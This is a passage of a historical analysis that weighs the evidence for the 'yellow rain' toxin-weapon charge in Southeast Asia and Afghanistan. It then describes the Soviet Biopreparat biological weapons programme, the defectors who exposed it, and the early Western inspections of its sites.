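The dates of the attacks were another weak point. Haig's report claimed that intelligence showed military activity at the time and place of every reported lethal attack. But three families the team interviewed, from houses ten metres apart, could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months. The team told Washington that the Hmong reckoned time by seasons. The exact dates in the earlier interviews had therefore probably come from the interviewers and interpreters, so matching intelligence to them proves little.

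The team's doctors found no medical confirmation of any of the 36 suspected attacks they investigated between December 1983 and June 1984. In November 1985 the team reported that its information on the Hmong was "too incomplete or implausible" to support a conclusion. The US government never made that finding public.

Haig's report also relied on a Lao pilot who had defected and believed he had fired poison rockets. A US Air Force major had questioned the pilot again more than a year before the report appeared. The major thought it very unlikely that the rockets had carried poison and suspected they had carried small metal darts. Merle Pribbenow, a CIA officer in the region from 1981 to 1983, wrote much later that he and his colleagues had questioned hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers, none of whom knew of any such weapon. Refugees handed in many samples of the alleged agent, but nobody recovered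 a shell, rocket or bomb shown to have held it.

### Leaves and powders

Refugees and soldiers gave yellow-spotted leaves, bark and scrapings to officials from at least seven countries. Western investigators could not visit the places where people said they had collected the samples, so they had to trust the strangers who had handled them. ABC News, for example, obtained a yellow powder that a Hmong soldier had reportedly scraped from plants in Laos. The soldier gave it to an American in a refugee camp, who gave it to the broadcaster, which sent it to a private laboratory. The laboratory put it into new vials and sent it to Joseph Rosen, a food scientist at Rutgers University.

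Rosen reported about 50 parts per million (ppm) each of three trichothecenes, 265 ppm of zearalenone, another mould toxin, and signs of polyethylene glycol, an industrial chemical. He argued that finding the mould toxins together with polyethylene glycol ruled out a natural origin. Ashton, Meselson and colleagues (1983) replied in *Origin of Yellow Rain* that industry made more than 100 million pounds of polyethylene glycol and its derivatives every year, for uses from treating paper to making detergents, and that the powder could have been contaminated at any stage of its journey. Laboratories testing the US government's samples had not reported polyethylene glycol.

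Mirocha's laboratory reported trichothecenes in five environmental samples. The highest reading came from a yellow powder, labelled C-168-81 by the Army, that had reportedly fallen from a twin-engined aircraft near Phu Bia in March 1981. Mirocha found 143 ppm of the trichothecene T-2 in the powder and 27 ppm of another trichothecene.

Other laboratories could not repeat these results. The US Army's chemical laboratory spent a year developing a reliable test, then found no trichothecenes in its portion of C-168-81, where it could have detected a few ppm. It also found none in any of the 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks that it eventually analysed. Britain's chemical defence laboratory at Porton Down found none in its portion of C-168-81, in about 50 environmental samples, or in 20 samples of blood and urine. A Swedish defence institute found none in about 50 samples, and French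 analysts had no positive results either.

Laboratory contamination is one possible explanation. Mirocha's group had published more than twenty papers on trichothecenes in the four years before it began testing for yellow rain, and had handled T-2 in far larger amounts than the traces it was looking for. Residue on glassware could produce a false positive, and both Porton Down and the Army laboratory found that they needed new glassware for every analysis. Nobody has shown that contamination occurred, and Mirocha told an interviewer in 2014 that he remained confident in his results.

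Watson and other defenders of the charge answered that the toxins had broken down before the government laboratories tested for them. A study at the US Naval Research Laboratory supported this, finding that trichothecenes react with plant material and disappear from the surface of a leaf in less than a week. That could explain why no toxins were found on leaves, but it does not explain C-168-81 well, because the powder was already about seven months old when Minnesota received it. The toxins would have had to survive those months and then disappear before the Army's test a year later.

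The early American claim also depended on controls, samples from places where nobody had reported an attack. By 1983 the published results showed trichothecenes in six of 63 environmental samples from alleged attacks and in none of 16 controls. Ashton and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups. If the toxins had been equally common in both, all 16 controls would still have tested negative about one time in four. At least nine of the controls also came from a different season, and none included bee droppings, which had by then become relevant.

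### Pollen and honeybees

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down put a yellow rain sample under an ordinary microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. American laboratories had been testing such material since 1979 without identifying its main ingredient. Investigators in several countries later examined at least 100 samples of yellow spots and powder, and all were mainly pollen.

At press briefings in November 1982, American officials suggested that the manufacturer had added pollen, of the kind that bees collect, to help the toxin stay in the body. Watson called it a "very clever mixture". But the dried material did not scatter as their explanation required. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the grains came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots contained the same mixture, even on a single leaf. A factory or spray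 tank would have produced a more uniform mixture.

In April 1983 Meselson and a colleague at MIT brought together 35 government and university experts in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Peter Ashton, a Harvard botanist, suggested that they telephone Thomas Seeley, a Yale biologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand. Seeley thought the spots were bee droppings. Honeybees digest the contents of pollen grains and excrete the empty shells, and the grains in the spots were hollow. Spots from an alleged attack in Laos averaged 3.2 mm across, close to the 3.3 mm average for droppings from an Asian honeybee. The spots and the droppings both occasionally contained bee hairs.

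Entomologists did not yet know whether Asian honeybees defecated together in large enough numbers to look like rain. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and Pongthep Akratanakul, a Thai bee specialist, saw it happen near Chiang Mai. A mass of bees left their nests, flew almost too high to see, and dropped hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more in a few minutes. The following month members of the American government team watched similar showers, one of which fell on the team's doctor and interpreter. In 1989, according to Distillations' *The Mystery of Yellow Rain* (2018), two biologists weighed hundreds of bees before and after flights and found that they came back 20% lighter. The flights were most common on hot days, and their probable purpose was to help keep the larvae cool, since a lighter bee gives off less heat.

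Bee droppings had also fallen on villages that were not at war with communist governments, although defenders of the charge asked why bees should defecate only on those that were. In 1976, villagers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu reported "yellow rain", and some feared that aircraft were dropping poison. Scientists from Nanjing University found no sign of illness, saw pollen under the microscope, and identified bee droppings. They published their findings in Chinese in 1977, but Western investigators did not learn of them until 1983. In a 1986 letter to Scientific American, Seeley and three colleagues added that some Thai villagers had recently blamed yellow showers on imaginary Burmese atomic tests. They also wondered whether bees lay behind a 1964 complaint in which Cambodia told the UN Security Council that American and South Vietnamese aircraft were spraying lethal yellow powder.

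The bee explanation identifies the yellow material beyond reasonable doubt, but it does not show what made people ill. It also applies only where these bees live, which excludes Afghanistan.

### Blood, urine and tissue

Researchers at Minnesota and Rutgers also reported trichothecenes in blood, urine or tissue from about 20 people who said they had been attacked. This was more direct evidence of exposure than toxins on a spotted leaf, but the timing was a problem. Refugees from Laos had to walk for weeks before anyone could take a sample, and most of the positive blood samples were taken one to ten weeks after the alleged attack. T-2 disappears much faster than that. US Army researchers who gave it to monkeys reported in 1988 that its main breakdown product was useful as a sign of exposure for only about six hours. If the laboratory readings were correct, the people had probably taken in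 the toxin long after the alleged attack, perhaps in food.

Meselson and his colleagues proposed mouldy food as the source of the toxins in 1983. Of the 26 positive samples of all kinds, 23 dated from mid-February to mid-April, the end of the dry season, when villagers were eating the last of their stores. The government had chosen healthy people as controls and had not matched their diet to the alleged victims'. An autopsy on a Khmer Rouge soldier who had died about five weeks after an alleged attack found far more concentrated T-2 in his stomach and intestines than in other organs. A meal in his last days would explain that more easily than an attack a month earlier.

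The toxins do occur naturally in the region, contrary to what American officials had claimed. Canadian scientists detected trichothecenes in the blood of five of 270 people in Thailand who had not reported an attack, and British scientists found them in Thai food crops in 1987. Watson objected that the Canadians' subjects were Thai soldiers in Bangkok with access to refrigerators, and so a poor comparison for Hmong villagers. She also pointed out that moulds from Thailand usually produced no trichothecenes when grown in the laboratory, and that no one in the region was known to have fallen ill from trichothecenes in grain.

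The amounts of toxin are also a problem for the food explanation. *Diversity of Mycotoxins in Stored Paddy Rice*, a survey of rice stores in Vietnam's Mekong Delta, found zearalenone in every sample from one province, but never above 255 micrograms per kilogram. Rosen's powder contained about a thousand times as much. Food could account for traces in blood, but high readings in powders need another cause, such as mould growing on the droppings, contamination or a real weapon. By 1986 the critics leaned towards laboratory error, because government laboratories had found no toxins in many samples, suggesting that the toxins were rare in this material.

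The results from alleged victims lost most of their value when the government checked them against its own controls. In April 1987 an officer at the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center, where Watson had led the work, listed Minnesota's results for 146 people whom the government had classed as controls. The laboratory had reported toxins in 24 of them, and the officer concluded that the samples could not serve as evidence of an attack. The rate had been higher among alleged victims in an earlier series, where nearly 40% of about 80 samples were positive. But the two groups had not been matched, and the original charge had been that the toxins never appeared in unexposed people.

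### What the critics have not explained

The United Nations tried to investigate while the events were recent. In December 1980 the General Assembly voted 78 to 17, with 36 abstentions, for an inquiry, and an Egyptian general, Ezmat Ezz, led a group of experts. Laos and Vietnam refused to let the group in, so it relied on interviews with refugees. In December 1982 the group reported that it could not consider the allegations proven, but that it "could not disregard the circumstantial evidence suggestive of the possible use" of some toxic chemical. Britain, France and Canada publicly supported the American charge, while Australia expressed doubts. Most other governments that had looked into the matter stayed silent, partly because they feared damaging arms control.

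Some specialists doubted that the refugees had imagined everything. H. Bruno Schiefer, a Canadian veterinary pathologist, allowed for exaggeration, hearsay and political pressure, but thought that so many reports from separate places probably had some basis in fact. He stressed that people, animals and plants had reportedly all suffered, which no known disease of the region would explain.

The most substantial defence of the refugees came in 2007. Rebecca Katz had inherited boxes of files from an official at the Defense Intelligence Agency and had helped to get more than 8,500 pages declassified. With Burton Singer, her adviser at Princeton, she weighed the evidence again in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* They concluded that it strongly supported the use of chemical or biological weapons in both Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, "although a definitive judgment cannot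 be made". Hillmer and Yang (2017), in *Ignorance as Bias*, summarise their main findings:

- In about 75% of the alleged attacks, witnesses had seen or heard an aircraft before a gas or powder fell.
- More than 60% of refugee reports from 1979 to 1982 agreed with other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths.
- Symptoms in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan were alike enough to suggest a common cause, most plausibly a Soviet link.
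- The pattern of illness fitted mass poisoning better than any natural disease.

The first two findings are weaker evidence than they seem. Troops were attacking the Hmong from the air, and a woman the American team interviewed said that aircraft passed over her village every two or three days. At that rate, many random dates would fall close to a flight. The match between flights and reported attacks would mean more if aircraft had rarely flown on days without a reported attack. The similarity of symptoms also conflicts with Guillemin's count, which found them varied. Yet Katz and Singer drew on a large set of medical records, and Singer complained that Meselson never published a rebuttal. Meselson and Robinson's 2008 chapter does not cite Katz and Singer's article.

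Hmong witnesses have also objected to how their accounts were treated. In 2012 the American radio programme *Radiolab* interviewed Eng Yang, who had visited villages after reported attacks, with his niece, the writer Kao Kalia Yang, translating. The presenters treated the bee explanation as settled and told him that his account was hearsay. According to Hillmer and Yang, the programme left out his remark that the Hmong harvested honey and knew what bee droppings looked like, as well as Katz and Singer's work, which its staff knew about. Hillmer regretted helping the producers find Eng Yang. He and his co-author, a biologist, take no position on whether yellow rain was a weapon but think the question needs more study.

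Yang's knowledge of bees does not settle what the spots were, because investigators showed bee droppings to several Hmong refugees who identified them as the poison. Akratanakul, a bee researcher, said he had never noticed such deposits before the controversy. But a person can misidentify the spots and still be right that something harmed the village. Meselson and Robinson accept that Lao and Vietnamese forces used riot-control agents such as tear gas. Tucker raises the possibility of an unknown incapacitating chemical, citing a 1969 American memorandum on four suspected cases in the Vietnam War. Heavy exposure to such agents might kill old people and small children. No physical evidence has confirmed this, and probably none could now.

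The Afghan part of the charge was even weaker. American officials cited traces of T-2 on a Soviet gas mask from near Kabul and a Dutch journalist's film of a helicopter dropping canisters on a village. The government team spent two weeks in Pakistan in October 1985 but could not reach a scientifically sound conclusion. Robert Gates conceded at his 1991 confirmation hearing to lead the CIA that the agency's claim about chemical warfare in Afghanistan had been "false".

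### A charge never withdrawn

Gates's remark is the closest a senior official has come to a retraction, and it did not cover Laos or Cambodia. In 1984 the Reagan administration included the charge in its first report to Congress on Soviet breaches of arms control. It was still repeating the charge in 1987, after its own laboratory and field team had failed to confirm it. The British government told Parliament in 1982 that it believed toxins had probably been used, and did not disclose until May 1986 that Porton Down had found none. Tucker wrote in 2001 that the United States had not retracted its assessment of Southeast Asia, and that Watson and two other analysts still stood by it. Distillations reported the same in 2018.

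No evidence from inside the Soviet Union has supported the charge. Ken Alibek, the defector who described the Sverdlovsk accident, doubted that the Soviet Union could have made mycotoxins in quantity without his knowing, but he admitted that he did not know the army's chemical programme or every part of its biological one. Laos and Vietnam could have helped their case by admitting the UN experts. Their refusal left them open to other governments' suspicion, but it could have come from either guilt or ordinary wartime secrecy.

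### How the charge weakened later ones

Doubts about the yellow rain accusations had also made people more skeptical of the Sverdlovsk charge, which turned out to be largely right. Later, Mirocha told Hillmer and Yang that Meselson had been wrong about Sverdlovsk, and offered this as a reason to doubt him about the bees. Neither inference is sound, since the evidence in the two cases was different, but people who can't examine the evidence have little to judge a claim by except the record of the person making it.

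Secrecy made the problem worse. When outsiders doubted the samples and interviews, officials answered that they had compelling intelligence they could not release. The 1986 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute advised readers to ignore such statements, because other governments had to judge a breach of international law on evidence they could see. Tucker later asked for the censored parts of the 1982 intelligence estimate, and the government refused on security grounds. He thought a government unwilling to expose some of its sources should not make such a serious charge in public.

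Douglas Feith, a former Reagan official, defended the decision to speak out. He told Tucker that intelligence is never complete, that demanding courtroom proof would let violators go unpunished, and that waiting would have put thousands of lives at risk. His argument is persuasive when a warning may stop an attack, and officials claimed that reported attacks fell in 1983 because of American pressure. But the drop coincided with more careful interviewing, so it does not show that the pressure worked.

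A 1992 commentary, *Weapons of War or Ravages of Nature*, compared choosing a standard of proof to a statistician's problem, because a stricter standard condemns fewer innocent states but lets more violators escape. Tucker suggests varying the standard with the response. Evidence that makes a breach more likely than not would justify a public question or a request for an inspection, while sanctions would need proof close to that required in a criminal trial. Haig's single unconfirmed sample would have supported a request for access, but he used it to announce a finding, and the administration could not then weaken its claim without embarrassment.

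Barry Erlick, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who believed the yellow rain accusations, thought the Soviet Union had learned that it could use toxins with impunity so long as it blocked the UN inquiry and did not attack Westerners. Even if the accusations were false, Moscow learned that it could refuse access with few consequences. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which also covers toxins, now gives inspectors the right to visit the scene of an alleged attack, take samples and interview victims, but no team with those rights existed in 1981.

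American officials repeated some of the same mistakes in August 1998, when the Clinton administration fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. The administration claimed that the factory had made a chemical weapon for Osama bin Laden's organisation, but its main public evidence was a single soil sample from near the site. No neutral laboratory had confirmed the test result, and nobody had tested control samples or documented who had handled the soil. The explanation persuaded few people abroad, and the factory's owner sued the US government.

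## Biopreparat, the Soviet programme inside civilian industry

While American officials were accusing the Soviet Union of using mould toxins in Southeast Asia, they knew little about a much larger breach of the BWC inside the Soviet Union. From the early 1970s the Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme and placed much of it in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially used microbes to make medicines and other products. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989.

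### Why the programme grew after the ban

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, written testimony for the US House of Representatives, Leitenberg (2014) dates the decision to expand the work to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

Part of the pressure came from scientists. Until 1964 the Soviet leadership had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee), wanted to catch up with the genetic engineering then emerging in the West. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, argues that Ovchinnikov won the money by presenting these methods as a military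 necessity. In a remark that Zilinskas allows may be apocryphal, Ovchinnikov complained that the party leadership would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". According to Pasechnik, who had heard about it from friends but never read it, Ovchinnikov put his case in a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971. Several former weapons scientists thought that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and wanted influence and funds. The General Staff made the final decision on new weapons, and General Yefim Smirnov was the main advocate there.

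The treaty did not deter the Soviet leadership. Davis writes in *Nuclear Blindness* (1999) that it regarded the agreement as a "worthless piece of paper" and did not believe the United States would really give up its biological weapons. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged this distrust by using a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, even after Nixon's renunciation of 1969, that a secret American programme continued. Officials at the National Security Council and the CIA found out in 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year.

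Historians disagree about how much harm it did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it a "horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme and thought it might have strengthened an existing suspicion. In his 2014 testimony, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that it had not affected the decision. He also noted that the Central Committee papers never mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

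### Military control and civilian cover

The Soviet government ordered the new work in a secret decree of 1973 and created Biopreparat the following year. Officially, Biopreparat belonged to the state administration for the microbiological industry. Its first head, Vsevolod Ogarkov, was a general, as was Yuri Kalinin, who still ran it after the Soviet Union collapsed. Many of its key staff came from a technical bureau of the Ministry of Defence.

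The ministry also kept its own institutes in Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk under the 15th Directorate, a small section of the General Staff. The Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised the development of all Soviet weapons, oversaw both the military and the civilian sides. The Ministry of Agriculture ran a separate programme against crops and livestock, and institutes of the Ministry of Health and the Academy of Sciences contributed research.

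By the late 1980s Biopreparat controlled Soviet production of vaccines and antibiotics, which gave it a lawful reason to own fermenters and employ thousands of microbiologists. It also had at least seven or eight standby plants. Soviet planners had devised this kind of plant in the 1950s, when they built chemical factories in Berdsk and Omutninsk that made ordinary products but could switch to biological agents if war approached. In peacetime a visitor would have seen a working factory. The main evidence of an unlawful purpose was the wartime plans, which officials kept secret.

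The staff themselves received different explanations of their work. Leitenberg, in lecture slides for CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, describes three levels:

- The "open legend" was that an institute did civilian research. About 15% of the work was in fact civilian, partly to give local people something to believe.
- The "closed legend", for staff with some clearance, was that the institute secretly worked on defence against biological attack.
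- Only staff with the highest clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 employees had it.

The closed legend gave employees a lawful explanation for the secrecy and the dangerous microbes. Institutes used post office box numbers as addresses, and two KGB departments at each one guarded its documents and communications. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, announced in 1975 that the BWC had entered into force but did not print Article I or Article II. Scientists at the military institutes knew about the treaty, and their superiors told them that the Americans were breaking it. Biopreparat scientists say that nobody told them about the treaty.

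Biopreparat's staff may have known more than they later claimed. Igor Domaradski, who headed its research council, said that only an infant could have failed to understand what the work was for. Former weapons scientists have an interest in claiming ignorance, but a junior technician in an institute of several thousand people could plausibly have believed the cover story.

### How many people and sites

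The layers of cover also make the programme hard to measure. The lowest estimate of Biopreparat's staff comes from Urban's *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993), a magazine article based on the first interview Pasechnik gave. The highest comes from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, whose figures Tucker reported in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999). The publisher's summary of Rimmington's *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) gives a figure between the two.

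| Source | People | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Urban | 25,000 at Biopreparat | No total |
| Rimmington | More than 30,000 at Biopreparat | No total |
| Alibek, in Issues in Science and Technology | 40,000 at Biopreparat, including 9,000 scientists and engineers; about 70,000 in the whole programme | 47 outside the military and 5 military |
| Leitenberg | No total | 40 to 50 in the whole programme, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea |
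| CISSM | No total | About 45 at Biopreparat alone |

The estimates probably differ partly because each person counted different things. Workers who packed antibiotics and standby plants that were never activated belonged to Biopreparat, but it is debatable whether they belonged to the weapons programme. All the estimates describe an enterprise far larger than any state would need for defence alone, but outsiders had none of these figures before 1989.

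### What Western intelligence saw

Davis writes in *Nuclear Blindness* that the end of the American programme and the signing of the BWC caused Western governments to "go to sleep" about other countries' weapons. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judged the intelligence of the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value" and that of the 1980s only a little better, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, an account of their book. Koblentz (2009) thinks American intelligence on the Soviet programme was "better than commonly understood", though he acknowledges serious problems.

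The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) gives some support to both views. Three years before Pasechnik defected, its analysts correctly told the public that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme and was using genetic engineering in it. They also noticed that the Soviet government made biotechnology a top industrial priority in 1974, the year it created Biopreparat. But the weapons installations they described belonged to the Ministry of Defence, and the main text does not mention Biopreparat. They said the army's Chemical Troops oversaw biological weapons development, whereas historians assign the military's role to the 15th Directorate.

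The agency's director admitted in the booklet's foreword that peaceful and military research on disease were "virtually indistinguishable". His analysts argued instead that the Soviet effort was too large for any peaceful purpose. But the booklet also described a Soviet industry that grew over a million tons of microbial protein a year for livestock feed, more than any other country, so a large fermentation plant was not in itself suspicious. It also repeated the yellow rain charge and a probably inflated death toll for Sverdlovsk. Its conclusion was broadly correct, but a sceptical reader in 1986 had good reasons to doubt it.

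American diplomats continued to ask about places they already knew. A State Department (1989) cable contains private questions for Moscow about the military institute in Sverdlovsk and Soviet military biology in general. Soviet officials had given the institute's location in August 1988 and corrected it that December.

### What Pasechnik and Alibek could know

Pasechnik defected during a business trip to Britain. He had accepted an offer to run his own institute in Leningrad in 1975, although its main work did not begin until about 1980. In 1993 he said he had left because the work disgusted him. He told MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, how Biopreparat divided its work among institutes, what its council discussed, and how he had learned the programme's aims from secret documents. His account was evidence of intent, which photographs of buildings could not have provided.

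He told Urban that he only learned after defecting that the work broke a treaty. He inferred from Biopreparat's size and budget that many senior officials must have known its purpose. Zilinskas explains that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about decisions at the top, including any plans for using the weapons. They did pick up some military secrets while working or relaxing with army scientists.

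Alibek, who reached the United States in 1992, had held a higher position than Pasechnik. He had run one of the largest production facilities before his promotion and had helped prepare the Soviet response to Western protests. He could confirm Pasechnik's account and describe other parts of the network, though he knew less about the army's institutes.

Later research confirms the core of what the two defectors said. The best support comes from papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, because the defectors had no part in writing them. On 15 May 1990 Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the defence industry, wrote to Gorbachev that by 1985 the Ministry of Defence had twelve biological "recipes and means for using them". Zaikov had no reason to invent this, though he also played down parts of the programme.

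Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that Soviet engineers never completed or tested a biological warhead for the SS-18, a missile that could reach the United States, although Alibek later described such warheads. According to the CISSM slides, the claim did not appear in his original debriefings. The delivery systems Leitenberg and Zilinskas could confirm could not reach the continental United States except Alaska, so any targets probably lay in Europe or China. They also found that the weapons in stock in 1990 still used older, unmodified strains, despite nearly two decades of research into genetic engineering. They found no production of mould toxins, which further weakens the yellow rain charge.

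These corrections also have limits. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists, mostly from the civilian side, so their account has some of the same gaps as the defectors' accounts. Zilinskas writes that the officers who ran the programme have spoken of it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Russian law now makes it a crime to reveal information about the programme. Rimmington used official documents about Biopreparat from the Russian state archives, but the military institutes remain closed, and no historian has established whom the weapons were meant for or when the Soviet Union would have used them.

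### The private protests of 1990 and 1991

British officials shared Pasechnik's information quietly with the United States. President George Bush did not mention it when he met Gorbachev in Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989, about five weeks after the defection. Officials in Moscow had realised what Pasechnik could reveal and were already arguing about how to answer questions. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the United States, according to the papers Hoffman published. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the proposal the next day and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

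On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest, telling the Foreign Ministry that they knew of a large secret programme. Leitenberg's testimony dates the protest to mid-March, but the Kremlin papers date it to May. Zaikov wrote his letter to Gorbachev on 15 May. When Alibek brought the Foreign Ministry the official reply that Biopreparat and the Military-Industrial Commission had drafted, Karpov told him, according to the CISSM slides, that he knew "none of what is written here is true".

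Two days after Zaikov's letter, Secretary of State James Baker summarised the American evidence for Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, in a car with only two interpreters present. They were going to see the monastery at Zagorsk, the town where the army had its virus institute. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true but would check. Bush raised the matter privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June. In late July officials met twice in Zaikov's office to prepare Shevardnadze's answer, and on 1 August he told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." Shevardnadze hinted at the episode in his memoirs and added that lying was "always unproductive".

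By July 1991 American and British leaders and diplomats had raised the programme with Gorbachev or Shevardnadze up to fifteen times. Each time, Gorbachev denied it or promised to find out. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role before May 1990 unclear, whereas Leitenberg is certain that he knew, citing Politburo papers that discuss the weapons from November 1986. Soviet military officials habitually misled the Politburo, so Gorbachev may not have known everything, but after Zaikov's letter of May 1990 he could not honestly deny that the programme existed.

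The two governments feared that a public accusation would weaken Gorbachev, with whom they were negotiating cuts to nuclear missiles and to the tanks and aircraft facing Western Europe. According to the slides, they told Soviet officials, "We don't want any public discussion. Let's settle quietly." The National Security Archive's *Washington Camp David Summit 30 Years Ago* (2020) lists German unification, the Soviet economic crisis and the standoff with the Baltic republics among the subjects of the June 1990 summit. Gorbachev was also losing ground to hardliners in the army and the KGB, the institutions that were protecting the weapons programme. If he had fallen, the West could have lost the arms agreements and the only Soviet leader likely to end the programme.

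The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were the BWC's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents. From late 1989 the United States and Britain had detailed evidence that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, but they did not share it with the other members. Soviet officials meanwhile continued to file yearly declarations describing a purely defensive programme. Outside specialists could not test Pasechnik's account, and the British press did not name him until January 1993.

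Publicity might not have worked any better, since a decade of public accusations over Sverdlovsk had brought neither access nor an admission. The private approach led to the first British and American visits to Biopreparat sites in January 1991 but did not end the programme. In August 1992, months after President Yeltsin banned the work, Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, and Lawrence Eagleburger, the acting US secretary of state, complained in another private letter that parts of it were continuing "covertly and without his knowledge".

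### Whether outsiders could have found it without insiders

Satellite images could locate the sites but seldom revealed their purpose. Smithson notes in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that biological weapons sites have few distinctive external features. Open-air tests on an island were harder to pass off as medical work than a vaccine plant was, but the army also tested protective equipment there. The Defense Intelligence Agency's 1986 map still labelled the island a "candidate" test site.

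Friendly visits did not help much either. On 6 October 1989, a few weeks before Pasechnik defected, the American biologist Joshua Lederberg led a delegation to Moscow to discuss the control of biological weapons with Soviet scientists. *Meeting of Working Groups of the US National Academy of Sciences* places the talks at the Shemyakin Institute, which Ovchinnikov had once directed. A later director has said that the institute was among those the government chose to carry out its secret decrees, though he described the work as biosecurity. A conference shows little about what trained inspectors could find, but foreigners who came to Biopreparat on business would also have encountered the civilian work first.

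Inspectors with a right to see whole sites would have done better. Pasechnik's institute had a chamber for tests with explosives, which is hard to explain in a medical laboratory. Samples of its microbes would have been less useful, because they would have matched the cover story. The institute was in the middle of a city and worked with harmless vaccine strains, leaving the dangerous ones to Obolensk, outside Moscow.

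The Politburo's discussions suggest that the prospect of inspections could have changed Soviet behaviour even if the inspectors had proved nothing. In November 1986 the Politburo began planning to destroy the stockpile and the weapon-filling lines within 18 months, because it expected the future Chemical Weapons Convention to bring foreign visitors to Soviet sites. Research was to continue. The Ministry of Defence and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, and destruction apparently did not start until late 1989. The prospect of visits would thus have led the Soviet Union to destroy its stockpile, a real gain, but this would also have removed the evidence that was hardest to explain as defence.

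Leitenberg concludes that, without verification, a state can cheat successfully on an arms control treaty for 18 years. Regular inspections would probably have made cheating harder and added to Western suspicions, but inspectors would have been unlikely to establish the purpose of the work unless an insider was willing to talk.

After Russia had admitted the programme, managers at Pasechnik's old institute still denied their part in it. Urban visited with a film crew in December 1992, after Russian diplomats had named the institute's city in a declaration to the United Nations. The new director, Yevgeny Sventitsky, told him that the institute had never had any direct contact with making biological weapons. Another scientist whispered to Urban not to believe the director.

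## What inspectors established in Russia and Iraq

In the 1990s foreign inspectors entered biological plants in two countries that had denied making biological weapons. British and American teams visited seven sites in the Soviet Union and then Russia between January 1991 and January 1994. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in April 1991 after the Gulf War, carried out the inspections in Iraq. Both groups found dual-use equipment. The teams in Russia arrived with detailed information from defectors and left convinced of a breach of the Convention, but had no proof they could show to others. UNSCOM started with much less information, yet by the end of August 1995 Iraq had admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

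### The first visits to Biopreparat

President Gorbachev agreed to the Russian visits in 1990, under private pressure from Washington and London. David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who took part in every visit, describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). The teams' own reports were still classified when he wrote, so outsiders depend heavily on his summary.

Officials first had to agree on how many sites the team would see, how long it could stay, what it could record and which vaccinations its members needed. These talks gave the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare a cover story for each institute. In January 1991 the team visited four Biopreparat institutes that the defector Vladimir Pasechnik had known well: Chekhov and Obolensk in the Moscow region, Koltsovo in Siberia, and his own former institute in Leningrad.

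Several things were inconsistent with the claim that the work was civilian. At Obolensk the hosts kept the team out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing airborne microbes, citing quarantine rules that Kelly calls spurious. At Koltsovo technical staff said they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them but could not explain why the virus was there. In Leningrad the hosts said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the sealed milling machines were for grinding salt.

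Claiming that an institute was purely civilian may have made it harder for the hosts to explain its test chambers. Biodefence would have been a lawful reason, but officials could not easily give it after that claim. They instead offered explanations involving salt and agriculture, which convinced no one on the inspection team.

The team still could not prove its suspicions because it had no useful access to documents, the two sides argued over samples, and the visits were too short to pursue any one question. Ken Alibek, who took part in the visits on the Soviet side, confirmed after defecting that his colleagues had deceived the visitors.

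Gorbachev's invitation had come without conditions, but by late 1990 Soviet officials expected return visits. In December 1991 a Soviet team, with British observers, toured four American sites: the Dugway test range in Utah, Fort Detrick, the former weapons plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, and a contractor in Pennsylvania that made vaccines for the army. They found derelict filling lines, old fermenters and decaying storage bunkers from the weapons programme that ended in 1969, and concluded that the United States had kept its capability in reserve. Kelly considers this conclusion an obvious attempt to match the Western charge. Still, the Soviet team faced the same problem as Western inspectors, since an abandoned weapons plant and one kept for future use can share many features.

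### The trilateral statement and the second round

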